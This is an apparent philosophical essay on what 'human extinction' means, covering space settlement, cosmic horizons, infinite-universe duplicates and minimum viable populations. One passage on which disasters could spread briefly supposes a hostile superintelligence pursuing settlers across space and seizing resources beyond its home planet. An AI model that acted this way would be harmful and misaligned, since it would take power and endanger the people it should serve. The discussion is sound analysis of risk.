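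The words "on Earth" cause a problem if people have built equally good lives on other planets by the time Earth becomes uninhabitable. Greaves would not call the loss of Earth's population an existential catastrophe in that case, because she holds that physical location has no moral importance in itself.

Deleting "on Earth" causes another problem. If an unrelated alien civilisation exists in a distant galaxy, intelligent, sentient life would continue after every human and every descendant of humans had died. Greaves thinks our extinction would still be a catastrophe, because what matters is the amount of value lost, not its share of all the value in the universe. The aliens would have had their good lives whether or not we survived, so they can't make up for the loss of ours.

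Greaves's final version is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". The phrase "Earth-originating" restricts humanity by ancestry rather than location. It covers a child born on Mars to parents who were also born there, since their line of life began on Earth, but not an alien who lands in Madrid. In the formula N(H, D, t) = 0, Greaves puts the restriction in H, the class of beings, so she can let D be all of space.

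Her argument about aliens works best if they are too far away to interact with us. If they are instead expanding through space and would settle the galaxies we leave empty, our extinction would allow more alien lives, and the overall loss might be much smaller than it first appeared. Such aliens could change how bad our extinction would be, but not whether we were extinct.

### Testing the reachable-only definition

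One could say that humanity is extinct when no humans remain in the reachable universe. There is some reason to ignore everything beyond it. Ćirković remarks in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* that observers who are permanently beyond our event horizon might as well live in a different universe. Tarsney and Wilkinson discuss in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* theories on which we can make moral decisions as if the part of the universe we can affect were all that exists. The restriction would also exclude any duplicates of humans in an infinite universe, since they would almost certainly be much too far away.

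But "reachable" is incomplete until someone specifies who is travelling, how and when.

Ord's 16.5 billion light years is the limit for light. A ship that holds a constant 10% of the speed of light can go only 10% as far, so it can reach only a thousandth of the volume. A ship that fires its engines once and then coasts covers less distance, because the expansion of space gradually slows it relative to the galaxies it passes. According to *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022), an object launched at 10% of light speed would coast about 850 million light years in comoving distance, roughly half as far as a ship that kept its speed up. A coasting ship would have to start at more than 1% of light speed to get past the Virgo cluster of galaxies, 50 million light years away. That is a hundred times faster than the chemical rockets people have launched so far, which are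 too slow to leave the Milky Way and so could reach only part of it.

The reachable universe may also be larger if uploaded minds count as human than if only beings with human bodies do. Ord thinks that flesh-and-blood humans would find journeys between groups of galaxies particularly difficult. Olson suggests in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) that ships could instead carry the information needed to rebuild human bodies or minds on arrival.

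Being able to reach a place is different from being able to hear from it. Suppose a civilisation spreads out from its home galaxy at a constant speed v, written as a fraction of the speed of light. Olson shows that the farthest settlement that can exchange n successive messages with home is at a comoving distance of

R(n) = v × R / (1 + n × v)

where R is the radius of the reachable universe. The first message goes from the settlement to home, the next is the reply, and so on. With n = 0, the formula gives the farthest settlement of all. If v is close to 1, then R(1) is half of R(0). A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so seven eighths of the civilisation could never report that it had arrived. A more modest speed of 26% of light would still leave half of it out of touch.

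The date matters because the reachable universe is shrinking. It currently loses about three galaxies a year, and in about 150 billion years it will contain only the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies that gravity binds to it.

### Extinction without a death

Suppose our descendants settle galaxies far outside the Local Group, and the last people in the Local Group eventually move out to join them. By 150 billion years from now, all of the new settlements have crossed the Earth's horizon. If D is the region reachable from the Earth at time t, then N(H, D, t) has fallen to zero and humanity is extinct, even though crossing the horizon harmed nobody and the settlers would not have noticed it.

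Ord expects most of a spacefaring civilisation's future to come after this point. Each isolated group of galaxies could support life for trillions of years, and he thinks this era could contain more lives than the one before it. A definition is badly flawed if it classifies humanity as extinct throughout the most populous part of its history.

One possible repair is to centre the region on the speaker instead of the Earth. But if two settlements, A and B, are beyond each other's horizons and everyone in A dies, the people in B can correctly say that humanity has survived, while the last person in A would also have been correct in saying that humanity was about to end. Whether extinction had happened would depend on the speaker's location, and the plain question of whether anyone was left would have no answer.

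Another repair is to fix the date, so that D always means the region reachable from Earth today. No descendant of people now on Earth could then leave D, even as the horizon closed in, because D includes everywhere that anyone setting out today or later can reach. If H includes only Earth's descendants, searching D would give the same count as searching all of space, and using the horizon would only make the definition depend on dark energy.

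Counting everyone connected to us by a chain of contacts would let back in the distant aliens that the rule was supposed to exclude. Two neighbouring galaxies may be able to influence each other even if one of them is just outside our reach. That galaxy may be able to influence a third, and so on. Ord points out that such chains link any two locations in the universe.

The simplest fix is to count all descendants of Earth wherever they are, as in Greaves's wording, so that humanity ends only when the last of them dies. Olson compares settlers we can never contact to our distant descendants, who may still matter to us although we will never meet them. This comparison is a reply to the possible objection that such settlers are nothing to us. Similarly, a family hasn't died out just because its living members will never meet its founders.

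A drawback of this repair is that if some of Earth's descendants lived beyond the horizon, the people at home might never be able to find out whether humanity was extinct. Separated settlements might also change so much that it became unclear whether they belonged to humanity, but that is a question for the membership rule and would arise just as easily on Earth.

### Three settlements

The choice of region can change a probability by a factor of ten. In a hypothetical case, humans live in three settlements, A, B and C. In the next century, each has an independent 10% chance of a local disaster that kills everyone in it, and there is a 1% chance of a shared disaster that destroys all three.

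Humanity as a whole goes extinct if the shared disaster happens, or if it doesn't and all three settlements suffer local disasters:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.011, or about 1.1%

Now suppose that A is the only settlement within our reach. The probability that nobody is left there is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109, or 10.9%

Someone who uses the reachable-only definition would put the chance of human extinction at 10.9%. In nine out of ten of the futures they count as extinction, people would still be living in B or C.

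The number of settlements affects the first figure but not the second:

| Settlements | Chance that everyone dies this century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% |
| 2 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 1.01% |
| 10 | 1.00% |

A second settlement greatly reduces the total risk, but a fourth barely changes it, because extra settlements don't make the shared disaster any less likely. With three settlements, halving the chance of the shared disaster would reduce the total risk to 0.6%, which is lower than any number of additional settlements could achieve.

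The benefit grows over time. If survivors rebuilt any lost settlements before each new century began, the chance of extinction within a thousand years would be about 10% with three settlements, compared with 68% with one.

The figures apply only if each settlement can survive alone. If B and C relied on A for medicine or spare parts, then losing A would eventually kill everyone, and the risk to humanity would be at least 10.9%.

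### Which disasters could spread

An asteroid impact or a supervolcano would affect only one planet. A pandemic could spread between planets by spacecraft, but a journey of several months would act as a quarantine for any disease that caused symptoms before arrival.

Distance also offers some protection in war. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg observes that a missile fired at Mars would take months to arrive, which would give its targets time to move. This would help people on a ship more than people in a city, since a ship can move more easily.

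Anything that can travel as information is harder to escape, because it moves at the speed of light. Ord worries about dangerous ideologies, and malicious software could spread in the same way. A hostile superintelligence might also pursue settlers across space. Olson quotes Bostrom's argument that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have reason to gather resources elsewhere to improve its calculations and defences. Olson adds that such a system would gain nothing from places too distant to send anything back. It might therefore leave the most remote settlements alone, but a superintelligence that wanted to transform the whole universe would have no reason to spare them.

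Some disasters could hit every settlement without spreading from one to another. The settlers might all have brought the same faulty technology, or an infection that takes decades to cause symptoms. They might all have been persuaded before they left that having children is wrong.

Nothing that starts in one settlement can affect another beyond its horizon. Ord expects this isolation to make a civilisation much more robust. Suppose that A, B and C drift out of each other's reach, and that this removes the 1% chance of a shared disaster. The probability that everyone dies in a given century falls from 1.1% to 0.1%. Yet the reachable-only definition would give the people in A a 10% chance of extinction, so it would be most misleading when separation had made humanity safest.

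### Does settling space make extinction less likely?

Ord compares a civilisation on many worlds to a species, which can outlive any of its individual members. On this view, settling other planets would help humanity survive the loss of any one of its worlds.

Critics reply that settlement could create new dangers. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in his 2020 book *Dark Skies* that a divided Solar System would be prone to war, and that technology for diverting asteroids from the Earth could also be used to aim them at it. Ord himself recognises that until settlements become isolated from each other, war or ideological conflict in one could spread to the rest.

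Both sides can agree that spreading out protects against local disasters. They disagree about how much it would raise the chance of a disaster that hits every settlement. In the example, three settlements are safer than one unless having them raises that chance from 1% to about 10.8%, so the critics would need to show that settlement was extraordinarily dangerous.

But the example assumes that most of the risk is local. Suppose instead that the chance of a local disaster is 1% and the chance of a shared disaster is 5%. The risk of extinction is then 5.95% with one settlement and 5.0% with three. If settlement raised the shared risk by even one percentage point, to 6%, humanity would be safer staying on Earth. The case for settlement is therefore strong if the main risks are asteroids and volcanoes, but much weaker if they are war or a superintelligence that could follow us.

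The reachable universe is shrinking too slowly to give us much reason to hurry. Ord calculates that if we waited a million years before setting out, we would lose only about 0.02% of the galaxies we can now reach, and that even a tiny improvement in our chances of surviving until the launch would justify a year's delay. Anyone who wants to settle Mars this century to prevent extinction therefore has to identify a disaster that might happen soon, would spare Mars, and would come after the settlement could survive without supplies from Earth.

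## Human extinction in an infinite universe

If "humanity" means only people from Earth and their descendants, it goes extinct when the last of them dies, however large the universe is. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006), in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, argue that the universe contains infinitely many civilisations exactly like ours. If they are right, and the people in those civilisations also count as human, nothing that happens on Earth could make humanity extinct.

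### The argument for duplicates

Knobe is a philosopher, and Olum and Vilenkin are physicists. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Space is infinite, so it contains infinitely many regions the size of our observable universe.
2. Only finitely many different histories can unfold in a region of that size.
3. Regions develop independently, and every history that the laws of physics allow has some chance of occurring in each of them.
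4. Therefore every such history occurs in infinitely many regions.

They think space is infinite because of inflation, the leading theory of the very early universe. According to this theory, an unstable, high-energy state called the false vacuum made space expand extremely fast. The false vacuum decays at random into ordinary space, but in most versions of the theory it expands faster than it decays, so inflation stops in some places but never everywhere. Each place where it has stopped is an "island universe", and ours is infinitely large as measured by people inside it.

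The claim that the number of possible histories is finite comes from quantum mechanics. In classical physics, two histories can differ by as little as you like, so there are infinitely many of them. In quantum mechanics, histories that are too similar interfere with one another and do not count as separate alternatives. In *Many worlds in one*, the physics paper behind the argument, Garriga and Vilenkin (2001) divide a region into small cells of space and time, and the possible values of a physical quantity into bins. With C cells and B bins, there are at most B^C histories, so three cells and two bins would give at most eight. If the cells are the size of atoms, the history of our observable universe takes up fewer than 10^150 of them, so the number of possible histories is enormous but finite.

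Now suppose that a particular history has probability p in each region. The chance that it fails to occur in any of n independent regions is

(1 − p)^n

which shrinks towards zero as n grows, however small p is. The same reasoning applies to the regions beyond any distance you choose, so the history occurs infinitely often with probability 1. One such history is that of the Earth up to this moment, including you. This doesn't mean that everything possible will happen to you, only that it will happen to some duplicate of you. Garriga and Vilenkin consider the argument plausible but far from a rigorous proof.

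### Why no local disaster would be enough

In the formula N(H, D, t) = 0, let H be all beings like us and D be all of space. If the argument is sound, N is infinite. A nuclear war that killed everyone on Earth would reduce the count by eight billion, but N would still be infinite.

In the earlier example of the three settlements, adding more settlements could never bring the risk of extinction below 1%, because one shared disaster could destroy them all. Regions that cannot affect each other share no such disaster, except one that the laws of physics bring about everywhere, such as an expansion of space that tears atoms apart. If each of n inhabited regions has an independent 10% chance of losing its people this century, the chance that all of them do is 0.1^n, which is zero for infinitely many regions.

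Even the death of the stars would not make humanity extinct in this sense. Garriga and Vilenkin expect nearly every civilisation to run out of energy, but random fluctuations of heat could in principle keep one supplied for any length of time. The chance of this falls steeply as the time gets longer but never reaches zero, so infinitely many civilisations outlive any given date. On this reading, the probability that humanity is extinct by 2100, or by any later year, is zero.

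The result depends on counting duplicates as human. Greaves's and Bostrom's definitions exclude duplicates because they did not originate on Earth. Whether duplicates belong to Homo sapiens depends on whether a species is an individual or a kind.

### Is space infinite?

Space is finite if it curves like the surface of a sphere. If it is flat, or curves the opposite way ("open"), it may be infinite. Cosmologists measure the curvature with a number, Ω_K, which is zero for flat space and positive for open space. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), which combines a large survey of galaxies with the oldest light in the universe, gives a value of 0.0021 ± 0.0011. That is about 2σ from zero, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

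*Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) also finds a 2.4σ preference for open space, though this drops below 2σ when the oldest light is treated differently. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) leaves out that light and finds a preference for open space that sometimes reaches about 3σ.

However, even a perfect measurement of curvature would not show that space is infinite. *The Topology of the Universe* (Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2026) calls the belief that it would a long-standing misconception. A flat space can be finite and have no edge, like the world of a video game in which a character who walks off the right side of the screen reappears on the left. Flat space has 18 possible shapes and open space has infinitely many, and some of each are finite.

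In a finite universe of this sort, light could travel all the way round, so we could see the same galaxy in several directions. Copi and colleagues call the extra images "clones". They would not be duplicates in the sense that matters here, because there would be only one Earth. If a disaster killed everyone on it, no copies of them would survive elsewhere.

Astronomers have searched the oldest light for the pairs of matching circles that such a shape would produce and found none. The shortest route around the universe and back to us must therefore be at least 98.5% as long as the diameter of the sphere from which that light reaches us. Future searches might raise the limit to about 120%. If space is finite but much larger than that, these searches would not show that it is finite.

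The argument doesn't need infinite space, since a large enough finite space would also contain duplicates. Yudkowsky's *For The People Who Are Still Alive* (2008) repeats an estimate from the cosmologist Max Tegmark that your nearest exact duplicate is, on average, no more than 10^(10^29) metres away. The observable universe is only about 10^27 metres across, so we can learn almost nothing from observation about whether space extends that far.

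Infinite space would not be enough without matter in it. Vinding's *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications* gives the example of the sequence 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, which is infinite but never returns to 1. Cosmologists usually assume that distant regions resemble ours on average. This fits observations, but nobody can check it beyond the observable universe.

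### Does inflation go on forever?

Inflation is eternal if the total volume of inflating space never shrinks to zero. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) makes this precise by measuring time in e-folds. In one e-fold, lengths grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, so volumes grow by a factor of e³, about 20. Inflation is eternal if, in the long run, at least about a twentieth of the inflating space is still inflating after each e-fold, because the growth of that remaining space then replaces the space that has stopped inflating.

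Physicists disagree about whether eternal inflation happens. The usual argument for it treats quantum uncertainty about a field as real random variation in the field from place to place. *Addressing the so called quantum/classical "divide" in gravitational contexts* (2025) rejects that step and concludes that there is no solid argument for eternal inflation. *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Swampland* (2025) attributes another objection to the physicist Tom Banks: eternal inflation requires infinitely many quantum states, but the entropy of the universe appears to be finite. The same review describes working models of eternal inflation, including one in which inflation looks eternal locally but stops after more than 400 e-folds.

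According to *A Multiverse Outside of the Swampland* (2024), if future measurements showed that space curves like a sphere, they would rule out eternal inflation followed by the slow, steady inflation that many models use to explain our own region. Current measurements slightly favour open space, which curves like a saddle, so they don't count against the theory in this way.

Coule (2003), in *Is there paradox with infinite space?*, doubts that inflation could make space infinite, even if it never ended. Inflation seems to have been going on for only a finite time, so a universe that began finite should still be finite. Knobe and colleagues answer that whether an island universe is finite depends on how one measures time. For someone outside it, it is finite at every moment and keeps growing. People inside it measure time from when inflation ended where they are, and measured that way, the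 whole infinite volume exists at once.

This affects the meaning of "at time t" in the extinction formula. Infinitely many people like us exist now by the inside clock, but the number might be finite at any moment by the outside clock, though it grows without limit. In that case, the chance that they all die out would be tiny rather than exactly zero.

Space might be infinite even if inflation is not eternal. In 1979, the cosmologist George Ellis and the oceanographer Geoffrey Brundrit argued, without relying on inflation, that an infinite universe with matter spread evenly through it should contain histories very similar to ours.

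### Does history have to repeat exactly?

In *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space*, Soler Gil and Alfonseca (2013) raise several doubts about whether histories repeat. Garriga and Vilenkin get a finite number of possible histories only by setting aside extreme conditions, such as the inside of a black hole, where energy density may have no upper limit. The points on a line form a larger infinity than the whole numbers, so if space is continuous, even an infinite universe could have more possible histories than planets, and every planet could have a different history.

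Soler Gil and Alfonseca also deny that there must be histories almost the same as ours. They argue that such histories fill a finite volume within an infinite space of possibilities, so their probability is zero. But this assumes that every part of that space is equally likely. Under the laws of physics, some outcomes are far likelier than others, so a finite part of an infinite space can have a probability above zero. They also argue that histories which begin slightly differently drift apart because the equations are chaotic. This is true of a typical pair, but among infinitely many pairs, some could still stay close for 14 billion years.

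Coule thinks human culture is too varied to repeat. His example is cellular automata, grids of coloured cells that change according to a rule. With blocks of 1,000 cells and ten colours, there are more possible rules than quantum states of the observable universe. However, a rule affects people's lives only if somebody uses it. If people in two regions use different rules, the regions have different histories, and Garriga and Vilenkin's count already includes both. The rules that people actually use cannot outnumber the histories in which they use them.

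Humanity would survive a disaster on Earth if even one other planet had beings who met the membership rule, even if their history differed from ours and included no Shakespeare. Similarly, the philosopher Jonathan Knutzen's argument in *Every History* requires only histories that nearly match ours and then diverge when somebody makes a choice.

Independence between regions is more important. If distant regions had to match ours in every detail, their people would die out whenever we did. Garriga and Vilenkin expect neighbouring regions to share some large-scale patterns in the oldest light, so they consider only regions that are far apart.

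### Fractions of an infinite number

If infinitely many civilisations survive and infinitely many die out, it is hard to say what fraction survives, because infinity divided by infinity has no definite value. The answer can depend on the order in which you count them. For example, half of the whole numbers are even if you list them as 1, 2, 3, 4, ... If you instead list two odd numbers before each even one, as in 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, ..., you still include every whole number once, but about a third of the numbers in any long stretch of the list are even.

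Knobe and colleagues solve this by starting with a finite sphere and taking the fraction of planets inside it that have some feature, such as life. They define the feature's frequency as the value this fraction approaches as the sphere grows, and they expect that value to be the same wherever the sphere is centred. For planets that start in the same state, the frequency of an outcome equals its quantum-mechanical probability.

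Forecasters who give "a 10% chance of extinction by 2100" usually mean to describe the strength of our evidence, though in an infinite universe one could also interpret the figure as the share of planets with exactly our history on which people die out by 2100. Suppose a supervolcano is already certain to erupt and kill everyone by then, although the best evidence gives this only a 10% chance. The same will happen on nearly every planet with exactly our history, so the share is close to 100%, but 10% is still a reasonable forecast given the evidence.

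The sphere method works within one island universe, but physicists have no agreed method for the whole of an eternally inflating spacetime, which is known as the measure problem. According to *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026), the available methods give widely varying predictions. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, describes one of the stranger consequences. Long after the stars have burned out, random fluctuations would occasionally produce a brain with false memories of a normal life. An endless future would contain infinitely many of these brains, so by a simple count almost every observer would be one.

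The measure problem makes it hard to say how common survival is. It casts less doubt on the claim that some people survive somewhere, because that claim doesn't depend on what fraction survive.

### Many worlds

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics has a similar implication. Quantum mechanics usually gives only probabilities for the result of a measurement. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result occurs, each in a separate branch of reality, whereas in the more traditional Copenhagen interpretation only one occurs. Janssen notes that the interpretations make identical predictions, so no experiment can tell them apart.

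If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, humanity survives in some branch whenever a disaster had any quantum chance of not happening, even if space is small. Knobe and colleagues' argument for duplicates in an infinite space doesn't depend on that interpretation. If both are correct, each branch contains its own infinite space full of duplicates.

The two pictures differ on whether people elsewhere share our ancestors, which matters for defining extinction. People in another branch do, because the branches were a single world until they split. Duplicates in distant space have their own ancestors, who only resemble ours.

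In *Forever and Again*, Turchin (2018) calls survival elsewhere in a vast or branching universe our last line of defence against existential risks. He recognises that this defence requires a "copy-friendly" theory of personal identity, on which a sufficiently similar copy of you is you. Otherwise, a survivor in another region or branch helps the people who die here no more than a surviving identical twin would.

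Vinding argues that neither picture has to change how we act. Someone who wants to reduce expected suffering should try equally hard to prevent a disaster whether it has a 1% chance of happening in a single world or is certain to happen in 1% of many worlds.

### Which reasons to prevent extinction survive

Knobe and colleagues ask whether someone who believes in infinitely many duplicates should worry less about a nuclear war or an asteroid that could destroy our civilisation. They say it depends on why the person was worried.

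Duplicates elsewhere in the universe don't affect concern for particular people. A father who sees his daughter crying will comfort her even if he believes that infinitely many identical girls are crying elsewhere, because he cares about her in particular. The same is true of self-interest. If you want to go jogging, a duplicate of you jogging elsewhere doesn't satisfy that desire.

Concern for a total is harder to defend. Someone might give money to a bird charity to increase the number of goldfinches, but if that number is already infinite, the donation cannot raise it. Total happiness has the same problem. Knobe and colleagues think we could instead adopt a modified principle, that it is right to increase the happiness of a finite group if nobody else is affected. By that standard, saving everyone on Earth would still be an improvement.

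An art collector may love a painting because they believe nothing else like it exists anywhere, but in an infinite universe this belief is false. Knobe and colleagues suggest that the collector might be satisfied if the painting is the only one of its kind within 10^100 parsecs, a distance far greater than the size of the observable universe. Likewise, if people fear extinction because they believe it would leave a universe with nothing like humanity in it, they are mistaken if the universe is infinite. They could still regret that nothing like humanity would exist within reach.

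The objection that extinction kills people still holds in an infinite universe, because everyone who dies is a particular person. Parfit's concern about the loss of future generations depends on something like the modified principle. People who value humanity for its own sake have to decide whether they value this humanity or only the existence of some humanity. An infinite universe weakens their concern about extinction only in the second case.

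### Knutzen's "Every History"

Knutzen argues more generally that if two hypotheses are both true, we can never make the world as a whole better or worse. The every history hypothesis is that the universe contains all physically possible finite histories. The powerlessness hypothesis is that nothing we do affects which of these histories are actual.

In Knutzen's main example, you can easily help a woman called Ayumi. Helping her makes her better off, so you make a local difference. But only some of your duplicates help hers. Suppose two thirds do. Your choice doesn't explain that proportion, which depends on the laws of physics, and it doesn't add a new kind of history to the universe, so in Knutzen's terms you have not made a global difference. The argument would still work if only 95% of possible histories occurred, since you could not change which ones did.

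One might object that the world as a whole is better if Ayumi is better off and nobody is worse off. Knutzen accepts that this principle may explain why you should help her. But he thinks your choice only determines whether you are in a history where Ayumi gets help or one where she doesn't, and that someone who cares only about total value, from no particular location, has no reason to mind which.

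This description leaves out the effect on Ayumi herself. If you refuse, she goes without help rather than moving to another history, and no duplicate's good fortune makes up for it. Knutzen's conclusion is convincing if the value of a universe depends only on its overall pattern of histories, but much less so if that value also depends on how each individual fares.

The powerlessness hypothesis also depends on the assumption that only the causal effects of a choice matter. Knobe and colleagues adopt this assumption, but they point out that if you choose to do something, most of your duplicates probably choose it too, so your choice is evidence about theirs. Someone who rejects the assumption could treat a decision to help Ayumi as a reason to expect more help throughout the universe.

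Knutzen concludes that moral principles requiring us to promote value must be limited in scope. We could not fulfil a duty to improve the whole universe, so the duty must be to improve things "around here". That area could still be very large and include everything we could ever affect.

Knutzen says that in an infinite universe, humanity goes extinct in the late Pleistocene in some histories and survives for billions of years in others. From a perspective that gives no special importance to our location, he sees no clear reason to care whether our own history ends early in the 22nd century or late in the 567th. Longtermists can reply that, as Tarsney and Wilkinson's work suggests, they can evaluate actions by considering only the part of the universe they can affect. Knutzen accepts that this may be coherent but says it doesn't explain why our part should matter to an impartial observer.

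Knutzen finds a better explanation in theories on which we have reasons to respond properly to valuable things, as well as or instead of reasons to produce more of them. Frick thinks we should preserve humanity because this is the fitting response to its value. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler adds that our own projects and traditions are closely connected to humanity's future, so we can care about it much as we care about our children. Neither reason becomes weaker if other humans exist far away. Knutzen doesn't regard his challenge as decisive, and he thinks that people who hold theories based on promoting value could also adopt a local perspective. A longtermist who did so would lose very little in practice, since we can't affect the rest of the universe.

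### Yudkowsky on the people in our own region

Yudkowsky uses the same cosmology to argue that people who already exist here matter more than people we might create. He calls a universe that is large compared with the number of possibilities a Big World. In a Big World, a baby who is not born here will be born somewhere else, so creating that baby here doesn't create anyone who would otherwise never exist. He therefore argues that we can do more good by improving people's lives. He would prefer 10^15 people in our region to 10^30 if each person in the smaller population could be 10^15 times better off.

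If he is right, extinction is still terrible for the people it kills, but Parfit's point about the people who would never exist is much weaker, because they would exist elsewhere.

In the comments on the essay, a reader called steven asked how anything we do could matter if every possible life occurs and it only matters that each occurs at least once. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that we could change the proportion of happy lives if we could not change which lives exist. These objections resemble Knutzen's powerlessness hypothesis and, if correct, would undermine the case for helping people as much as the case for creating them. Yudkowsky replied that we might be able to change how much of a mind or a future exists, a quantity he called "reality-fluid" to remind himself how confused he was about it.

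Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, argued that Yudkowsky's view could lead to neglect of the people it was supposed to favour. If the aim is to raise the proportion of each person's copies that live well, a few extra happy copies make almost no difference for kinds of people who are common across the universe, as people like us probably are. A superintelligence would need fewer resources to raise the proportion for rare and exotic beings, so it would create happy copies of them instead. Yudkowsky answered that this assumes nobody's experience ever really ends in death, because a copy somewhere always continues it.

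He also argued more simply that new people add less value once the universe already contains a great variety of people. Another commenter asked whether unusual people would become more important if we discovered that the universe was small. Yudkowsky's position implies that they would, since he agreed that diversity would matter much more if the Earth had the only civilisation. How bad it would be to lose future generations would then depend partly on the size of the universe, which we may never know.

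His claim about responsibility is easier to accept. He says that once people have been born in our region, it is up to us to give them a good future. This responsibility does not depend on reality-fluid or the number of duplicates. But the claim gives no reason to ignore future generations, because people born here in 2100 will be in our region too.

### Three ways to limit the claim

Forecasters who give a 6% chance of extinction are talking about us, and they can do so without denying that space might be infinite. There are at least three ways to make this explicit: restricting the region, requiring shared ancestry, or speaking of "our civilisation". The table shows whether extinction, or the end of our civilisation, has happened in four cases where the people described are the only ones left.

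| Who is left | No humans within a fixed region around the Earth | No descendants of people on Earth | "Our civilisation" has ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates far outside the region | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Descendants of ours who have left the region | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Survivors on Earth who live by hunting and gathering | No | No | Probably |
| People in another quantum branch | Yes, if the region is in this branch only | No, unless the rule excludes other branches | Unclear |

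Counting only humans within a fixed region, such as everything within 50 billion light years of the Earth, would exclude the duplicates, because they are likely to be vastly farther away. But the boundary would be arbitrary, and humanity could count as extinct because its last members had crossed it. Using the region reachable from the Earth today instead would avoid this problem, but if dark energy is fading, that region may be unlimited and include duplicates as well.

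Defining humanity by shared ancestry requires no boundary in space and includes our descendants wherever they live. "Earth" has to mean this particular planet, since our duplicates call theirs Earth too. The shared ancestors also have to be people or other living things, because all the regions in Knobe and colleagues' argument have a common physical origin in inflation. The main drawback is that two populations could differ only in origin, yet only one would count as humanity. Anyone who values humanity purely for its abilities or achievements will find it hard to explain why that difference should matter.

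Knobe and colleagues write of "our civilisation". Like "my daughter", this phrase refers to one particular thing, even if duplicates exist elsewhere. But a civilisation can end while its people live on, as happened when the Western Roman Empire fell. A forecast that our civilisation will end is therefore not a forecast of human extinction, and the end of our civilisation could be much more probable. It is also unclear whether settlers who had been out of contact with Earth for a million years would still belong to our civilisation.

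For most purposes, shared ancestry is the best of the three because it changes the ordinary meaning of "human extinction" least. Anyone who believes in many worlds also has to require that the descendants live in this branch, since almost any disaster would leave some alive in another branch.

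## When humanity counts as extinct: survivors, permanence and deadlines

People may agree that humanity means people from Earth and their descendants, wherever they live. They can still disagree about whether humanity is extinct if a few people are left, or if nobody is left but machines will later raise new people from frozen embryos. They may also have different deadlines in mind.

### How few is too few

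Writers on extinction use at least three thresholds:

- Humanity is extinct when its last member dies, which is the usual rule in biology.
- Humanity is extinct when too few people remain to sustain a population. Conservationists call an animal species in this position "functionally extinct".
- Humanity is extinct when its population falls below a fixed number, such as the 5,000 in Karger's forecasting tournament.

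Finneron-Burns challenges the biological rule with a case she calls Last Man Standing. A catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can meet their physical needs and reproduce but can't rebuild the population. Humanity is not extinct under the biological rule, but she doubts that people who work on existential risk would be reassured if a few happy people survived. Her own definition requires reason, culture and flourishing, so she concludes that humanity has already gone extinct in this case.

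Finneron-Burns also connects the case to an old puzzle about heaps. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to make it one, yet heaps exist. Similarly, one person may not be enough for "humanity", but nobody can say how many people are. She takes this as evidence against defining humanity as all living humans.

However, that definition is vague only if we insist that one or two living people are too few to count as humanity. Her own definition is also vague, because nobody knows exactly how many people it takes to sustain a culture. A band of 50 hunter-gatherers, for example, has songs, medicine and jokes but no physics.

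Her case is troubling mainly because the couple have no prospect of recovery. If they were going to have a billion descendants, few people would say that humanity was over. A large population can also be doomed. If a virus sterilised all 8.2 billion people tomorrow, humanity would have no more of a future than the couple do.

| Who is left | Has the last person died? | Are there too few to sustain a population? | Are there fewer than 5,000? |
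|---|---|---|---|
| A couple who can't rebuild | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4,000 people whose descendants recover | No | No | Yes |
| 20,000 people in isolated bands that are dying out | No | Yes | No |
| 8.2 billion sterile people | No | No, but they are doomed | No |

The threshold also affects when humanity counts as extinct. If a disaster in 2095 left 300 people who slowly died out over the next 60 years, humanity would be extinct by 2100 under the tournament's rule but not until 2155 under the biological one. With a fixed number, forecasters don't have to judge the survivors' prospects, but a population that later recovers can be counted as extinct.

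### The minimum viable population

A minimum viable population is the smallest population that has a good chance of lasting for a chosen period. Torres gives a range of 150 to 40,000 for humans. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction, uses 100 to 1,000, assuming a reasonable balance of men and women.

These numbers differ partly because people have different periods in mind. A small population loses genetic variety by chance, since some people have no children and others pass on only some of their genes. In the simplest model, the share of variety left after t generations is

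(1 − 1/(2N))^t

where N is the effective population size, which is roughly the number of people who contribute equally to the next generation. To keep 90% of its variety for 10 generations, or about 250 years, a population needs an N of about 50. It needs about 500 for 100 generations and about 5,000 for 1,000 generations.

The total population has to be larger than the effective size, because it includes children and old people, and because some couples have more children than others. If the effective size is a third of the total, the three figures become 150, 1,500 and 15,000.

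Estimates of the smallest viable population also depend on how much safety people want. A group of 150 might have enough genetic variety but die out after one bad harvest. In 2014, the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended a population of 40,000 for a starship voyage of only about 150 years, because he wanted the travellers to stay in good health.

Falling below the minimum doesn't make extinction inevitable. Rodriguez notes that the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They do have higher rates of several inherited diseases.

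The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, warned in a 2025 report that even a viable group of survivors could face a high risk of extinction, because they would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). Viability is therefore a matter of degree, which makes it hard to use as a cut-off. The tournament's threshold of 5,000 is well inside the range of estimates of the minimum viable population, so people can reasonably disagree about whether a population that small would be doomed.

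### From catastrophe to the last survivor

The world has about 8.2 billion people. A disaster that killed 99.99% of them would be far worse than any in history, but it would leave about 820,000 people, roughly the population of San Francisco.

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 billion |
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
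| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99994% | 5,000 |

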